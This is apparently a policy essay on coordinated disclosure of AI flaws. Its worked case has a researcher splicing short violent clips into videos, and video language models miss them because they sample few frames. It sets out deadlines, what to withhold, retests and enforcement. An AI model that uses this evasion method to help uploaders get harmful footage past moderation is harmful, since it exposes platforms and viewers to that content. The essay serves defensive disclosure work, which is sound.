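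Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that without their reporting system, filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more. When they announced the system in July, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. One route for reports leads to CERT/CC, whose experts can contact affected companies and assign CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

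Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. FLARE-AI does not keep one, but every recipient still has to protect its own copy of the reports.

### A case: five models that miss a short clip

Suppose a researcher inserts a four-second violent clip into each of 100 two-minute videos and tests five open video language models. Each model samples 16 frames and misses about 90 of the clips. With 64 frames, each misses about 30, but processing each video then takes four times as many tokens. The researcher suspects that closed services have the same weakness but hasn't tested any.

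Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would treat this as five reports, each judged against a different model card. A promise in the card to describe videos accurately would support the complaint, but a warning that the model may miss events shorter than eight seconds would put it out of scope. The closed services would receive no report, because a report has to include examples of their wrong answers. Under *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, one report could reach all five developers and any closed service likely to share the flaw. Delivering a report doesn't settle whether the company has to act on it, so a norm needs both the wide notice and the appeals process.

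For the open models, 100 videos are enough. If a model misses 90 of them, its true miss rate on similar videos is probably between 83% and 94%, and few companies would respond differently to 83% than to 94%. Variety in the videos matters more than a larger sample. Cao and colleagues used only ten harmful clips in each category, so their results may partly reflect those particular clips.

The researcher should also test the ordinary videos without the clips, to measure false alarms, and the clips on their own, to check that the model can recognise them. Repeating the main test with more frames shows how much of the problem comes from sampling. Cao and colleagues ran all their experiments on two high-end consumer graphics cards, so most companies could repeat such a test.

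For the closed services, the researcher can test a few harmless clips through an ordinary account if the terms allow it. Otherwise, the researcher should state in the notice that the service is untested and include a test the company can run.

A fair threshold for contacting a company whose system hasn't been tested is a specific reason to expect the flaw, such as a published limit on the number of frames. Suspicion alone is a poor reason to write to fifty companies, because the people who receive security reports may already have many to handle. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the team behind the encryption software OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70.

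Some recipients need more detail than others. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to coordinate the response to critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards proposed basing early access on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act and how well it can keep information secure. By that standard, a platform's moderation team should get the full report, while a company that summarises lectures can wait for a public warning.

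A duty to track down every affected company could discourage small teams from doing the research. The norm need only require one report, sent to the developers of the tested models and to a coordinator, who would then find the other affected companies. Researchers who fear legal trouble could ask the coordinator to withhold their names, but they would still need a safe harbour because a company might identify them through the account used for testing.

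### A deadline that doesn't wait for a complete fix

A researcher who had to wait for a complete fix might never publish. Even with 64 frames, the models miss 30 clips in 100, and a company may decide it can't afford that many frames.

Existing policies differ on how much it should matter whether a flaw can be fixed. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that it gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. It counts a flaw as one only if a specific and feasible technical fix exists. People could argue for months about whether quadrupling the number of frames a system analyses is feasible. Transluce also has a more general aim of warning developers first where that is likely to reduce harm. That aim is a better guide for this case because a platform can reduce harm without a fix, for example by sending more videos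 to human reviewers.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not anyone has fixed it. It will shorten that deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic will cut its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in January 2027, partly because another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Both deadlines cover flaws these companies report to others, and Anthropic's change does not generally apply to flaws outsiders report in its products.

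Thirty days seems too short for video. Changing the number of frames requires no retraining, but a platform has to find computing capacity and check how many harmless videos it would start flagging. Sixty days is a reasonable compromise, with 30 more for a company that commits to a dated plan. Both deadlines fall within the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend.

| Day | What happens |
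|---|---|
| 0 | The developers and the coordinator get the full report, untested services get a test to run, and the public gets a general warning |
| 15 | The coordinator contacts any company that hasn't replied |
| 60 | The researcher publishes, unless a company has committed to a dated plan |
| 90 | The researcher publishes in any case |

By day 60, each company should be able to say whether the flaw affects it and what it has done so far. A partial measure may require little extra computation. If a platform used four times as many frames on only the riskiest 5% of uploads, its total token use would rise by 15%. A well-disguised clip might stay out of that 5%, so the platform should also sample some other uploads at random.

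OpenAI's plan for software lists reasons to revisit a disclosure timetable: attackers are already using the flaw, the details leak, a public patch reveals the flaw, or stalled repairs put users at greater risk. These reasons also apply to video, with small changes. For example, if one service announced that it had raised its frame rate to catch brief violent clips, it would reveal the problem to people attacking other services. If uploaders were already using the method, the researcher could publish the finding within days so that platforms and viewers could protect themselves, but that wouldn't be a reason to release the altered videos.

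### What to publish and what to hold back

The warning on day 0 can say that several open models often miss brief events and that nobody should use such a model as the only check on a video. It should leave out clip lengths, the most effective settings and the names of closed services that might share the flaw. An uploader would learn little from this warning, since Google already acknowledges that its default frame rate can miss split-second changes. For a new perturbation attack, even a general warning might help skilled attackers find the method, so the researcher would have more reason to wait before issuing one.

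The full paper can follow at the deadline, with miss rates for the open models. Results that show which settings work best against a particular closed service should go only to that service and the coordinator.

The researcher should decide separately whether to release the code. In this case the code only inserts one clip into another video, so it can be released with the paper, but code for computing perturbations would need restricted access or a longer delay. The public version should include harmless clips in place of the violent originals, which should stay private even after every company has responded.

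A disclosure norm can get warnings to platforms and keep researchers from giving malicious uploaders ready-to-use attack material, even though the uploaders won't follow any of its rules.

### Retests and disputed reports

A company that has changed its sampling should retest it on more than the original videos. When 64 evenly spaced frames are sampled from a two-minute video, every four-second clip contains at least two of them, but a one-second clip contains one only about half the time. Retesting with only four-second clips would therefore make the remedy look more effective than it is.

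The retest should therefore include new clips of different lengths as well as harmless videos. The automatic checks that Cattell and colleagues propose could repeat the retest after each model update. The results should include the frame settings, because a platform may use different ones from the developer.

Some companies will reply that their systems are expected to miss brief events. Cattell and colleagues use Facebook's moderation to show why an outsider can't easily judge this claim. A researcher can pick examples that make a working system look broken, and a company can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. An independent panel could examine the company's data in confidence and rule on the claim.

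The panel would need members who understand both statistics and the platform's content rules, and funding that doesn't depend on the company under review. Until such a panel exists, CERT/CC could assess disputed reports and publish a notice about those it accepts. Bugcrowd and HackerOne also offer appeals or mediation, but they work for the companies whose programmes they host.

A company might use an appeal to silence a critic by calling a report out of scope or keeping it under review indefinitely. The deadline should therefore keep running during an appeal. A researcher whose report is rejected could lose a reward or official recognition of the flaw, but should keep the right to publish.

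### Who could enforce it?

Conferences could act soonest, because they can refuse a paper. In 2024, leading security conferences recommended but did not require a discussion of ethics where relevant, according to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). An overwhelming majority of the papers the study examined, 839 in all, had no such discussion. The technical papers that did discuss ethics mostly focused on responsible disclosure, so a stricter rule would build on existing practice.

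A conference could require researchers to state whom they told about the attack and when, or why they told nobody. To preserve anonymous review, the organisers could check the notices without showing them to reviewers. The rule would still come late for a paper already posted online, and it wouldn't oblige any company to respond.

Funders can act earlier by requiring a disclosure plan before experiments begin and paying for the time it takes. They could also favour evaluators who meet AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluation that requires a published disclosure policy. But funders can't impose these conditions on hobbyists or companies that pay for their own research.

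Companies can influence researchers by offering rewards and legal promises only to those who follow their rules, but nobody makes the companies deliver what they offer. Companies have also been slow to address AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues found that they did so only after academic papers and real incidents had identified those risks.

The law can bind companies as well as researchers. Longpre and colleagues point out that US guidance on medical-device security already includes coordinated disclosure. *Policy Pulse* notes that under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report exploited flaws through a single EU platform. Lawmakers could similarly require video services to acknowledge reports of missed content and answer them by a fixed date.

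A legal duty on researchers to report flaws would be riskier. If it covered every flaw and carried penalties, people who now report voluntarily might stop testing, and a government could use it to delay embarrassing findings. Conferences and funders are better suited to setting rules for researchers because they can make exceptions for small projects and models without users. Legislation is better suited to companies' duty to respond, since a conference has little power over a company that ignores a report.
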